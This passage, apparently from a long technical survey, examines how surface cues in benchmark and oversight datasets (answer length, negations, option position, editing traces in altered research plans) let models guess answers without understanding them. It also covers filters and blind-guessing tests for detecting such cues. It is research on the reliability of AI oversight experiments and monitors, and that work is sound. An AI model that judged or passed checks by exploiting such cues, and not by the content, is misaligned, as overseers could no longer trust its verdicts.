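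Audit-Prune, the algorithm that Namjoo and colleagues propose, deals with this by recalculating after every removal. It gives each pair a score for how strongly the pair supports the pattern that the classifier exploits. For each feature, let *d* be the right answer's value minus the wrong answer's, divided by the standard deviation of that feature across the set. Let *w* be the feature's weight in the logistic regression. Then

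score of a pair = sum of |*w*| × |*d*| over the features on which the pair leans the same way as the set as a whole

Suppose there are only two features, number of negations with a weight of 0.8 and word count with a weight of 0.2, and right answers in the set tend to be higher in both. In one pair, the right answer is 1.5 standard deviations higher in negations and 0.5 higher in word count, so the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.3. In another pair, the right answer is longer by the same amount but 1.5 standard deviations lower in negations. Only its length follows the trend, so the pair scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The algorithm removes the first pair and keeps the second, which helps to balance the set.

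The full algorithm repeats this until the set passes a threshold:

1. Score every pair and remove the one with the highest score.
2. Refit the classifier on the remaining pairs and recalculate the AUC.
3. Repeat until the AUC is no higher than the chosen threshold.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and return any that would leave the AUC at or below the threshold. Keep making passes until no more pairs can return.

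With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, including 89 it had removed and then put back. On these pairs, the six features give an AUC of 0.528 and an accuracy of 52.2%. The refitting is essential, because when Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and removed them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, however many pairs they dropped.

The figure of 0.528 is somewhat optimistic, because the algorithm chose these pairs to make it low. Namjoo and colleagues note that it was estimated after selection. A guesser that had no part in the selection would give a more independent check.

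They also tested whether the smaller set still ranks models in the same order. Across 14 openly available models, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.915, where 1 means an identical order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them were lower than Audit-Prune's subset. This result is reassuring for anyone who wants a drop-in replacement, but it's hard to say what the ideal value would be, because a successful repair should change the ranking if some models had been gaining more from the cues than others.

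The subset also has a different mix of topics. It keeps 14 of 16 pairs on misquotations, but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 3 of 16 on nutrition. Namjoo and colleagues describe the pruning as broad, and all 37 categories do keep at least one pair. Still, an overseer's accuracy could easily change between the two versions because the questions are different, even if the overseer never used a cue.

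### AFLite, the earlier filter

Audit-Prune can only remove cues that someone thought to list, whereas AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, needs no list. AFLite represents each item by an embedding, a series of numbers that a language model computes from the text and that captures much of its wording and meaning. It then trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the set and uses each to predict the labels of the rest. An item's predictability is the share of the predictions for it that are correct. AFLite removes the most predictable items, repeats the process on what remains, and stops when the set reaches a minimum size or too few predictable items are left.

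Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI, with these results:

| | Original SNLI | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, both sentences | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| Same model, without the caption | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The classifier without the caption lost much of its advantage, although 48.5% is still well above a third. The fall in human accuracy is more troubling. Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove genuinely easy items along with those that contain a cue, because it doesn't distinguish between the reasons an item is predictable. In an oversight experiment, accuracy on the filtered set would then fall both because cues were removed and because easy items were removed, so the size of the fall would not measure how much the cues had inflated the original score.

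Namjoo and colleagues compared the two filters on TruthfulQA, where each left 476 pairs. A classifier using the six features had an AUC of 0.603 after AFLite and 0.528 after Audit-Prune, compared with 0.715 on random subsets of the same size. They don't find this surprising, since Audit-Prune targets those six features. For the same reason, the comparison can't show which filter leaves fewer cues overall. A classifier using embeddings might well have a lower AUC after AFLite than after Audit-Prune.

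### A test set with the cues reversed

A more demanding test of a cleaned dataset is whether classifiers trained on it still rely on the cue. Namjoo and colleagues tested this on their 131 pairs with reversed cues, where the false answers, rather than the true ones, open with a negation. The true answers have 7 to 10 words and the false ones 13 to 18.

These false answers were hard to write. In early batches the model, Claude Opus 4.5, often made them true by accident, because adding "no" to a misconception tends to deny it. The revised prompt specified negations that still assert the false claim. For example, one false answer about juice diets begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". A second model checked every pair, and the researchers then verified each one against written sources. Some of the false answers are a little strained, and an automatic check flagged 40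 of them for drifting from the original claim.

Namjoo and colleagues then trained nine classifiers to tell true answers from false ones, each using the internal representations of a different language model. They trained each classifier separately on all of TruthfulQA, on random subsets of 476 pairs, and on the 476 pairs that Audit-Prune kept. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% on the reversed pairs after training on the full set, so it preferred the false answer nearly three times out of four. Training on the cleaned set raised its score to 45.0%. Training on random subsets of the same size gave 24.2%, so the smaller size of the cleaned set does not explain the improvement. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount, and none got significantly worse.

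Several of these classifiers had evidently learned from the full dataset to recognise the style of a true answer. An overseer model trained on labelled pairs would run the same risk, and so might a person who gets feedback after each verdict. Cleaning stopped the Llama classifier from being misled, but its score of 45.0% is still no better than guessing, so it had learned little about truth that it could use on these pairs.

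Claude wrote the second set of 131 pairs about neutral facts, with instructions not to think about negation, hedging or length. Training on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA instead of the full one did not significantly change how any of the nine classifiers performed on these pairs. However, the classifier that uses only the six surface features scored 59.5% when trained on the full version and 67.9% when trained on the cleaned one. True and false answers therefore still differed in form, so telling a model to ignore form does not guarantee that its answers will be free of such cues. The classifier may have scored higher after training on the cleaned version because its weights depended less on negation, which matters less for open-ended questions.

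### Cues that six features miss

The six features leave out nearly all of an answer's vocabulary. On SNLI, a classifier using them reached 55.8% accuracy with two labels, whereas the one Gururangan and colleagues trained on words reached 67% with three. The word "sleeping", for example, suggests a contradiction, but counts of negations and hedges don't capture it. The word lists are also in English and fairly short, and include "doesn't" and "wasn't" but not "isn't". Adding 13 more words, such as "without" and "hardly", made almost no difference on TruthfulQA, though it might on other datasets.

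Logistic regression can learn that longer answers are more often wrong, but not that medium-length answers are. If the right answers in a set had either 5 or 25 words and all the wrong ones had 15, a person would notice within minutes, while a logistic regression on word count would do no better than chance. Plotting each feature separately for right and wrong answers would reveal the pattern, as would a slightly more flexible classifier.

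Classifiers that see only the answer also miss cues that depend on the question and answer together. Real datasets have such cues even when nobody plants code words. In SNLI, 8.8% of the sentences that follow from their caption use only words from that caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. When Feng and colleagues gave a classifier the last noun of the caption along with the sentence, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The added noun let it solve 15% of the items that had been misclassified from the sentence alone. For example, the word "camera" led it to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling.

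A low AUC therefore shows only that the six features reveal little, as Namjoo and colleagues say of their own cleaned set, and a stronger guesser may find more. Feng and colleagues give the example of SWAG, a common-sense test whose creators selected wrong answers that fooled a group of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger language model that saw the full items, solved it easily. Filters that use a language model as the guesser can fail in the same way against a better model.

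## Language models that guess with the question hidden

A language model can use everything in an answer that the six counts leave out, and it can also draw on some knowledge of the subject. Balepur and colleagues showed in 2024 that getting a model to guess without seeing the question takes little more than a prompt. Their prompt gives 5 to 25 solved items, then the four options of a new item, labeled A to D, and then the word "Answer".

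They tried this with four openly available models on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model scored significantly higher than it would have by always choosing the most common letter, and the largest gain was 33 percentage points. Larger models tended to do better. Within the LLaMA-2 family, accuracy rose from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters, and again at 70 billion.

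All three benchmarks were public, so the models might have memorised them. To check, Balepur and colleagues kept the question but made the options uninformative. In one version all four options were copies of the right answer, in another they were blank, and in a third there were no options at all. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and barely. These results don't rule out every kind of memorisation. A model that remembered the text of the right answer but not its letter would fail all three versions, yet could still recognise that text among four different options.

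When a reply contained no usable letter, Balepur and colleagues scored it ¼, the expected score of a random guess. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. They left out chat models because these may learn to refuse a prompt with no question. They compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the options instead of asking for a letter. One of the larger models, Qwen2-72B, scored over 50% on four of the six benchmarks.

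### Prompted and trained guessers

Balepur and colleagues also trained T5, an older and smaller model, to guess from the options alone. On ARC, it did hardly better than always choosing the most common letter, a baseline that prompted models had beaten. On HellaSwag, it reached 72.1%, compared with 58.5% for the best prompted model. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the prompted models did better on ARC because of knowledge from their much longer original training. A set that passes a test with one of these guessers could therefore fail with the other.

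Fine-tuning (further training) a more capable model combines the two. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the 4-billion-parameter model that reached 83% on the two-option TruthfulQA. DeBERTa, an older model about an eighth of the size, did about as well on that set but learned nothing from sets with ten options. A small trained guesser may therefore score at chance because its training failed rather than because the set has no cues.

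Some of the cues Qwen3-4B could use to guess the right answer are easy to see. In a biology question from MMLU-Pro, the right option lists six components of a cell and each of the nine others lists three. In a chemistry question, the right answer is "0" and all the other options end in "J/K".

Cleaning a set using only a prompted guesser can leave it easier for a fine-tuned one. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag whose creators tried to remove the original's faults, and prompted models do score lower on it with the passage hidden. But the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. The problem seems to be worse when a model writes both the questions and the options. YourBench, a tool that generates both from a document, produced an imitation of MMLU on which the fine-tuned guesser scored 61%, compared with 39% on the real one.

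### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop showing models the answer options. They propose answer matching, in which a model answers the question in its own words and a second model decides whether that answer matches the reference answer. They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

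| How a model's answers to MATH were graded | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judges the answer without the reference | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Most of the disagreement in the last row came from problems the model got right only when it could see the options. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, small matching models agreed with human graders nearly as well as the graders agreed with each other.

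Many multiple-choice questions make sense only with their options, so the method can't use them. The filter kept only questions with a single answer that someone could reach without seeing the options. It removed more than half the questions, and law, psychology and history lost the most. Chandak and colleagues add that matching doesn't suit proofs, translations or code, and that they did not test whether the matcher could wrongly accept a vague answer.

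Answer matching would also change what an oversight experiment measures. It would eliminate cues in constructed wrong answers by eliminating those answers, but the experiment would then test whether people can produce answers, while an overseer has to judge answers produced by someone else. The row in which DeepSeek v3 judges without the reference is closer to the overseer's job. On the two sets with human grading, when leading models judged answers this way, over 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. Experimenters could still use answer matching by asking overseers to describe the error they found and having a model compare that description with the record of the planted error.

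### Eight orders for each exam question

The most thorough study of hidden-question guessing is Ovcharov's work on the Ukrainian judges' examination. The commission that selects judges had published all 11,990 questions, with official answers, two years before the main runs in August 2026. Ovcharov did more runs in November.

Option length is of little help in guessing the answer here. Always choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%, and choosing the longest in characters scores 27.8%. Another possible clue is that the right options quote the law and the wrong ones don't. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of the questions, the search found exactly one of the four options, and that option was right 65.1% of the time, or in 12.8% of all questions. Ovcharov points out that this is below chance, but it counts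 the remaining questions as if they were all answered wrongly. Guessing at random on those would bring the total to about 33%. Quotation is therefore a somewhat useful clue, though there is little sign that the models used it. In a small pilot, one model did better on questions whose right option quotes a statute and another did worse, but neither difference was clear.

The main guesser was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It was told that the four options belonged to a hidden legal question and had to give the letter of the one most likely to be correct. Haiku received each set of options in eight random orders and was right 38.3% of the time.

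If every reply were an independent guess with a ¼ chance of success, the number of correct replies per question would follow a binomial distribution:

P(*k* correct out of 8) = C(8, *k*) × 0.25^*k* × 0.75^(8 − *k*)

Here C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* replies are correct. The real results look nothing like this:

| Correct replies out of 8 | Questions expected from guessing | Questions observed |
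|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,200 | 3,517 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1,419 |

Haiku answered 11.8% of the questions correctly in all eight orders. This is weaker evidence of cues than the comparison with 0.2 suggests. Even in a set with no cues, a guesser that always picks the alphabetically first option would be right in all eight orders on about a quarter of the questions, because shuffling doesn't affect its choice. The 1,419 questions show that Haiku's choices depended on what the options said, while the evidence that those choices tended to be right is its average of 38.3%.

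Ovcharov then tried to clean the set by removing every question that Haiku got right at least five times out of eight. A model guessing independently each time would do that on 2.7% of questions. Ovcharov also removed a few questions for which Haiku had given too few usable replies. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 questions. Other models then tried the same questions in their published order.

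### Two corrections for position habits

Each question has its options in only one order, so a model's tendency to pick certain positions affects the score again. Llama 3.1 8B chose option A 92% of the time. In the cleaned set, the correct option is A for 29.0% of the questions, B for 24.5%, C for 24.1% and D for 22.3%.

Ovcharov's first correction is to calculate what the model's choice of positions would earn by itself. Let *q* be the share of the model's answers that fall on a position, and *k* the share of questions whose right option is there. If the choices have nothing to do with the content, then on average

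habit score = *q*(A)*k*(A) + *q*(B)*k*(B) + *q*(C)*k*(C) + *q*(D)*k*(D)

Llama's habit score is 0.92 × 0.290 + 0 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223, or about 28.6% (28.7% with unrounded shares). Its blind accuracy was 29.2%, an excess of only half a point. Without the correction, Llama would seem to get more information from the options than DeepSeek R1, a far stronger model that scored 25.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spread its answers almost evenly, so its habit score is 25.0%. Its blind accuracy was 51.5%, an excess of 26.5 points.

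The other correction needs more runs but cancels out the habit. Ovcharov showed 400 of the cleaned questions four times each, with the right option first, second, third and last, while the wrong options kept their order. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks the last position 45% of the time. It will be right 45% of the time when the right option is last, and its accuracy for each other position will likewise equal how often it picks that position. Since the model always picks one of the four, the four accuracies must add up to 100% and average 25%, however strong the habit. If they add up to anything else, the content affected the choice.

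| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 1.085 | 27.1% | 23.9–30.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1.427 | 35.7% | 32.5–38.9% |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 2.009 | 50.2% | 46.1–54.2% |

Sonnet has by far the strongest position bias of the three. It was right 12.2% of the time when the correct option came first and 65.0% of the time when the correct option came last, but the sum shows that it also used the options' content. Nova Pro's result is consistent with guessing.

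The same check works for pairs of answers, which are common in oversight experiments. A guesser that ignores content and picks the first answer 70% of the time will score 70% when the right answer is first and 30% when it is second, which adds up to 1. If it scored 90% and 50%, the sum would be 1.4, and its blind accuracy without the preference for the first answer would be 70%.

### Why filtering against one model failed

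The cleaned set was far from clean for better models:

| Model | Blind accuracy on questions kept | Excess over habit | Blind accuracy on a sample of questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (used for filtering) | 20.4% | −4.3 points | 80.0% |
| Nova Pro | 23.2% | −1.4 points | 64.5% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | +8.1 points | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | +26.5 points | 78.9% |

In the November runs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% on the kept questions, 24 points above its habit, and GPT-5.4 scored 10.5 points above its own. The problem therefore affects models from more than one company.

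Haiku's own low score is almost no evidence of whether the filter worked. The guesser that goes by alphabetical order will also score zero if an experimenter removes every question it gets right, even though the set never had a cue for it to use. Filtering leaves the questions on which the filtering model prefers a wrong option, and a model that shares its preferences will get them wrong too. Ovcharov found that ten of the twelve other models in the August runs chose the same option as Haiku between 42% and 53% of the time, when independent choices would agree about 25% of the time.

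This may also explain why most of the weaker models look harmless on the cleaned set. Nova Pro is at chance on the questions that Ovcharov kept, but its average over the kept and removed questions, weighted by the number of each, would be about 36.5%. The same calculation gives about 60% for GPT-5.6. Nova Pro could evidently use something in the options, but the filter removed many of the questions where this helped and kept those where it led to a wrong answer.

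Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting that fewer questions will survive. Cao and colleagues tried something similar with 17 models, and their results show how many questions this can remove. They showed each model the options in four shuffled orders and flagged a question if the model was right at least twice. Random guessing meets this threshold 26% of the time, so 17 models guessing independently would together flag over 99% of the questions in a set with no cues. Real models agree with each other more than that, so more questions survive, but one of the six benchmarks still had too few left to use. Adding more orders would not fully solve this, because a model with a consistent but arbitrary preference will answer about a quarter of the questions correctly in every order.

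### Guessing or remembering

Cao and colleagues attribute most of models' success with the question hidden to their having seen the test questions during training. When they kept the right option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions on the same subject, Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They take this as a sign that the model had memorised particular sets of options. However, the replacement also prevents a model from comparing the original options, so an option that stood out among them may no longer stand out.

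They also trained LLaMA-2-7B on the test questions for 15 MMLU subjects. Its blind accuracy on those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%, so memory can produce high scores, but this doesn't show that it produced the released models' scores. Blind accuracy also rose on 15 subjects left out of the training, from 27.7% to 36.5%, perhaps because the model had learned patterns common to the whole benchmark, like the guessers that Chandak and colleagues trained.

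Ovcharov tested for memorization more directly by hiding one wrong option and asking the model to supply its exact wording. A model can't work out the wording from the law because an examiner invented the option. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close on 8.6% of the questions and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so some of the examination may well have been in their training data. But neither model did better at blind guessing on those questions. The samples were small, and Ovcharov could not test an equally strong model whose training ended before the examination was public, because none was available.

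Many oversight experiments take their questions and right answers from public benchmarks such as GSM8K, so these may be in the guessing model's training data, while wrong answers written after the model was trained can't be. A model that recognises the published answer can pick out the constructed one even if the wrong answer contains no cue.

### Rewriting the wrong options

One remedy for wrong options that are easy to reject because they don't sound like real law is to use real law instead. Ovcharov replaced the wrong options in 197 questions with right answers to other questions from the same branch of law, matched for type and length. Sonnet 4.6's score fell only from 79.2% to 74.6% with the question visible, but from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance, with the question hidden.

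A guesser that scores below chance can beat chance by reversing its preference, as with an AUC below 0.5. Ovcharov calls the rewritten set as exploitable as the original, which seems too strong for questions with four options. Sonnet was right 16.8% of the time, so someone who avoided its choice and picked at random from the other three would be right (1 − 0.168)/3 of the time, or about 28%, compared with 25% by chance. A guesser that ranked all the options might do better. With only two options, a guesser that is right 17% of the time would be right 83% of the time if it chose the other answer.

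Choosing the replacements differently did not help. When Ovcharov picked options that resembled the question, the wrong options resembled each other and the right one stood out. Picking options that resembled the right answer reversed the cue instead of removing it.

### Options that only point to the question

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem because its options only refer to statements in the question. For each question, it takes two to five statements from Swiss law examinations and draws the wrong options at random from the combinations of statements that include at least one mistake. The longest option in the four-option set has 33 characters.

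Ovcharov gave 1,655 of these questions to Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6. Both models scored 22.8% with the questions hidden, compared with 64.2% and 80.8%, respectively, with the questions visible. The blind score is slightly below chance (95% interval 20.8% to 24.9%), but someone who guessed at random among the options a model didn't choose would still score only about 26%.

The statements in LEXam are part of the question, so the blind guesser can't see them, but anyone taking the test can. If false statements tended to contain the word "always", a test-taker could exploit this and Ovcharov's blind test would not detect it. Similarly, an experimenter who moved constructed wrong answers into the question and had the overseer choose between "i" and "ii" would bring blind accuracy down to chance without removing any cues. To detect such cues, the guesser has to see the statements, with only the facts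 of the case withheld.

### The result depends on the guesser

A blind result applies only to the model that did the guessing, and the choice of model affects the score more than the wording of the prompt does. Across five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.6 scored between 46.3% and 52.4% on 400 of the cleaned questions, and Sonnet scored between 31.0% and 34.3%. Asking Sonnet to think step by step brought no statistically significant gain with the question hidden, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6 points higher at its default level of reasoning than at the low level Ovcharov used for the main run. Letting the guesser reason would be sensible.

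Combining guessers can also hide the best one's results. The *BenchMarker* toolkit by Balepur and colleagues takes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Voting makes the result steadier, but an item that only one of the three can solve blind will usually pass. To look for cues that an overseer could use, an experimenter needs at least one guesser as capable as the overseer, and has to repeat the test for each more capable overseer. Anyone who claims that a set is cue-free should name the guesser and say whether it was trained on similar items. A strong guesser's success may come partly from knowledge of the subject, especially in law.

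Ovcharov's figures don't apply directly to oversight experiments. Examiners wrote the options to test future judges, and the study included no human readers, so nobody knows how a Ukrainian lawyer would do with the questions hidden. The closest Ovcharov came to testing constructed wrong answers was a small trial in which Sonnet 4.6 wrote new wrong options for 113 questions and a second model checked that they were wrong. Sonnet's blind accuracy was 38.1% on its own versions and 27.4% on the examiners' originals. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but Ovcharov still advises against testing a model on wrong options written by a model from the same family. Oversight experimenters can easily follow this advice by using one model family to write the wrong answers and another as the overseer.

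## Blind tests on long answers

Hiding the question from a multiple-choice guesser usually removes most of the information needed for the task. It removes much less when the answer is a research plan, a proof, an essay or the record of an AI agent's work, because these answers reveal much of their context. For example, a reader can work out much of the research question from the methods and measurements in a research plan. The guesser also often sees only one answer and has no others to compare it with.

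The cues in long answers are also different. If a researcher makes a wrong answer by editing a right one, most of the text stays the same, and the cues are in or near the edit. The new sentence may be more formal than its neighbours, or a later paragraph may still mention a step that the edit removed.

If a model writes the whole answer, weak cues can add up over its length. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 had to tell real course reviews from model-written ones. It was right 93% of the time on whole reviews but only 60% of the time on single sentences, where it flagged 37% of the model-written ones and 16% of the real ones. If a review had nine sentences and the flags were independent, calling it model-written when three or more sentences were flagged would be right about 77% of the time. The gap between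 77% and 93% suggests that whole reviews also contain cues that no single sentence does, such as the order of topics.

### A benchmark of altered research plans

Ebadian and colleagues made the 1,858 pairs of plans in *Tampered ML* from 981 machine-learning papers. A typical plan has about 1,050 words. To alter one, Claude Opus 4.6 first used a list of facts about the experiment to choose a flaw, and then edited the text. The researchers separated these steps so that the edit would change the method rather than the style. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text, or about 20 words, and every edit changed less than 10%.

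Each pair then had to pass several checks by language models, and a pair that failed could be repaired once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone checked for telltale signs, while the checks that the original plan was faithful to its paper used a majority vote over several calls.

Ebadian and colleagues report no test of a guesser that lacked the research context. Every judging prompt in the appendices, including the one for scoring plans one at a time, gives the model the phenomenon, the hypothesis and the research question. Their accuracy figures therefore all come from models that had the information needed to do the task.

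### Accuracy on pairs and on single plans

The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the original plan in both orders on about 78% to 79% of pairs, where random guessing would score 25%. Counted separately for each order, their accuracy was 86% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%. The two measures differ much more for Opus 4.6, which scored 43% in both orders and 66% per order, so it must have been right in exactly one order on about 46% of pairs and wrong in both on about 11%.

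This inconsistency is some evidence that the pairs contain no strong cue Opus 4.6 could use, because a plan that looks edited should look edited in either position. But the benchmark's difficulty filter may already have removed the pairs with an obvious cue.

Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each plan alone, from 0 to 100, on a sample of 1,000 pairs. A model got a pair right if its average score over three attempts was higher for the original, with half credit for a tie. Every model was 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate than when it saw the two plans together. Opus 5 was still the most accurate, at 68.8%.

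Part of the drop must come from the harder task, because a single plan doesn't show the overseer exactly which detail to think about, as two plans side by side do. Cues visible only by comparison, such as a slightly longer sentence, would also disappear. The size of the drop can't separate these explanations, but testing a blind guesser on both arrangements might. The single-plan figure is more relevant to how well a model would review real proposals, since they don't come with a flawless version to compare them with.

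### Checking the reasons against the known flaw

A model that is right in only one order may have favoured the plan shown first. To check whether models had identified the flaw, Ebadian and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 each model's reasoning and a description of the flaw. Of the 8,781 answers checked, from 19 models, 85.5% identified the changed detail, what it had changed to and why this was a flaw. Another 14.4% pointed to the right detail but gave a different reason, and only eight answers found no flaw. Two other judge models largely agreed with Opus 4.7 on a sample.

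This is good evidence that the models usually understood the flaw they described, but weaker evidence about cues. An overseer who follows a cue tends to choose the same plan in both orders, and the audit left out answers that were right in both. Also, the plans differ by only about 20 words, so a model that compares them can hardly avoid mentioning the changed detail. Explaining the harm takes more understanding, but a model could notice a sign of editing first and work out the explanation afterwards.

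In another experiment, on 896 difficult pairs, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt revealed that one plan contained a deliberately injected flaw. Ebadian and colleagues see this as a sign that the models can recover from many errors when told there is a defect to find. That is plausible, especially since critiques of both plans also helped without revealing the injection. However, a model told about the injection also has a reason to treat signs of editing as evidence of which plan is flawed.

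### What the human validation covers

People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one person per pair. They first chose the sounder plan without knowing which one was altered. After seeing the answer, they judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to make the altered plan clearly worse. The sample included extra pairs that strong models had failed, so Ebadian and colleagues weighted the results by how common each level of difficulty is in the benchmark:

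| Number of three top models correct in both orders | Pairs in the benchmark | Pairs reviewed | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| 1 | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| 2 | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| 3 | 963 | 41 | 93% |

Weighting the last column by the second gives an estimate that 86% of pairs are valid, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. The unweighted estimate is 79%.

The first stage was label-blind, meaning that reviewers knew one plan contained a flaw but not which one. They saw the research context and both plans, with the differences highlighted. Because they could see the task, this was not a blind test in the sense used here. They could find the flaw by thinking about the experiment or guess from the look of the edit, and we can't tell from their choice which they did.

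The reviewers picked the original in 123 cases and the altered plan in 73, and marked 14 as unclear. An obvious cue would probably have produced a more lopsided result, given the highlighting. Even on the 41 pairs that all three top models solved, the reviewers picked the original only 66% of the time. The models may be better at the task, or they may use a cue that people overlook.

The pairs that reviewers rejected could be useful for finding cues. If the change isn't really a flaw, a judge has no sound reason to prefer the original but could still identify it from traces of editing. Above-chance accuracy on such pairs would therefore have to come from something else, such as cues or memory of the published paper. Measuring this well would take many more pairs than the 17 that reviewers judged outright invalid.

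### Why a model's approval is weaker than a classifier's failure

Sonnet's approval of a pair is weaker evidence than the failure of a classifier trained to pick out the altered plans. Sonnet judges one pair at a time, so it can detect only what looks odd within that pair. Suppose the edit adds a phrase like "following standard practice" to one plan in five and never removes it. The phrase wouldn't look odd in any single pair, but a classifier trained on hundreds of pairs could learn to reject the plan with the added phrase. If it guessed at random on the other pairs, it would be right 60% of the time.

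People also miss regularities that trained detectors find. *iTAG* (2026) compares how well people and detectors tell generated passages from real ones, using F1, a score that penalises both missed passages and false alarms. On text made from templates, people scored 0.81 and each of four detectors scored at least 0.96. On text written directly by a language model, the gap was small, with people at 0.57 and the detectors between 0.58 and 0.64. A model acting as reader may do better than people, but measuring how many cues it misses requires testing it on pairs with known cues.

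Other benchmarks of altered papers also depend on a model's opinion. One filter in *FLAWS* prompts a model to judge whether a model reviewing the paper could easily identify the inserted error, and rejects the error if so. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* uses a checklist instead of a single overall opinion, with a fixed rule that rejects edits that look like typos. One of its authors then examined 40 of the surviving edits and judged 33 valid. That audit is useful for checking the labels, but a valid error can still contain a cue.

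A classifier's failure is also limited evidence, because a stronger classifier might succeed and because the score depends on how the researcher divides the data. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that one classifier scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about filmed scenes, with random folds but 38.8 when all the questions about a scene stayed in the same fold. *Tampered ML* has nearly two pairs per paper, so a researcher testing a classifier on it should keep each paper's pairs in the same fold.

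Such a test would take few resources to run on the public part of the benchmark. Ebadian and colleagues ask people not to train models on the data, so a researcher would need an exception to train a diagnostic classifier. They also warn that future models trained on the pairs may learn surface cues from the construction process.

### Ways to withhold the task

The simplest option is to hide the problem statement. In *Tampered ML*, that would mean showing the plans without the research context. This would probably withhold too little, because one of the construction checks requires each original plan to make sense on its own.

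A mathematical solution also reveals much of the problem it answers. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a reward model, which scores answers, to pick the best of eight attempts by a small Llama model at each maths problem. The chosen solutions were right 35.2% of the time when the reward model could see the problem and 32.2% when it couldn't, compared with 24.8% without any selection. None of the attempts was wrong on purpose, so traces of deliberate errors can't explain the reward model's success with the problem hidden.

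Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge the consistency of a solution more than its relation to the problem. Another explanation is that a solution restates enough of the problem for a reader to check most of the steps. In either case, a high blind score on worked solutions doesn't show that they contain cues. Attaching a different problem is no better as a test, because it misleads the guesser. When Xu and colleagues shuffled the problems, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below accuracy without selection.

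A researcher could instead show only the edited passage in its two versions. The guesser would then read about 20 words instead of 1,050, so a cue in those words would be easier to find. But the guesser would not see any clash with the surrounding style or any later reference to something the edit removed. The guesser could also find some flaws directly, since "tune the settings on the test set" is bad practice in almost any experiment.

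If the overseer sees single answers, the researcher must also choose passages from unaltered answers to mix in. These should be passages that the editor could have chosen to alter. If all the flaws are in sections about evaluation and the other passages come from anywhere, the guesser can succeed just by recognising the topic.

Masking technical content means replacing methods, datasets and numbers with placeholders. If the same thing always gets the same placeholder, readers can still see the flaw in "tune on SET-1 and report results on SET-1". Using a new placeholder for each mention would hide the flaw, but would also hide contradictions left by a careless edit. Both kinds of masking remove cues in the technical words themselves, such as frequent round numbers. Masking by fixed rules is safer than having a model paraphrase the text, because the model might remove the odd phrasing that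 the test is meant to detect.

The most thorough option is to keep only features of style and layout, such as sentence lengths, hedging words, headings and step numbers. A guesser that sees only these features can rarely do the task, though a proof that skips a necessary case may be shorter because of the error itself. But these features miss most of the wording, and a small edit barely changes them over a whole document. Suppose that altering a plan always adds 10 words, while plans vary in length with a standard deviation of 200 words. Length would identify the altered plan in every pair, but its AUC over single plans would be only about 0.51. The features should therefore describe the difference between the two plans or, for a single answer, the difference between a passage and its neighbours.

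It makes sense to use several of these views, because a high score with only the problem hidden could come from ordinary error-finding. A high score from style and layout alone is fairly clear evidence of a cue.

### An invented agent record

As an illustration, suppose that a customer asks an AI agent to cancel an order and refund the money. The record of its work looks like this, with a footer that gives the number of tool calls as 3:

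| Step | Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Look up the order | Not shipped, €60 paid |
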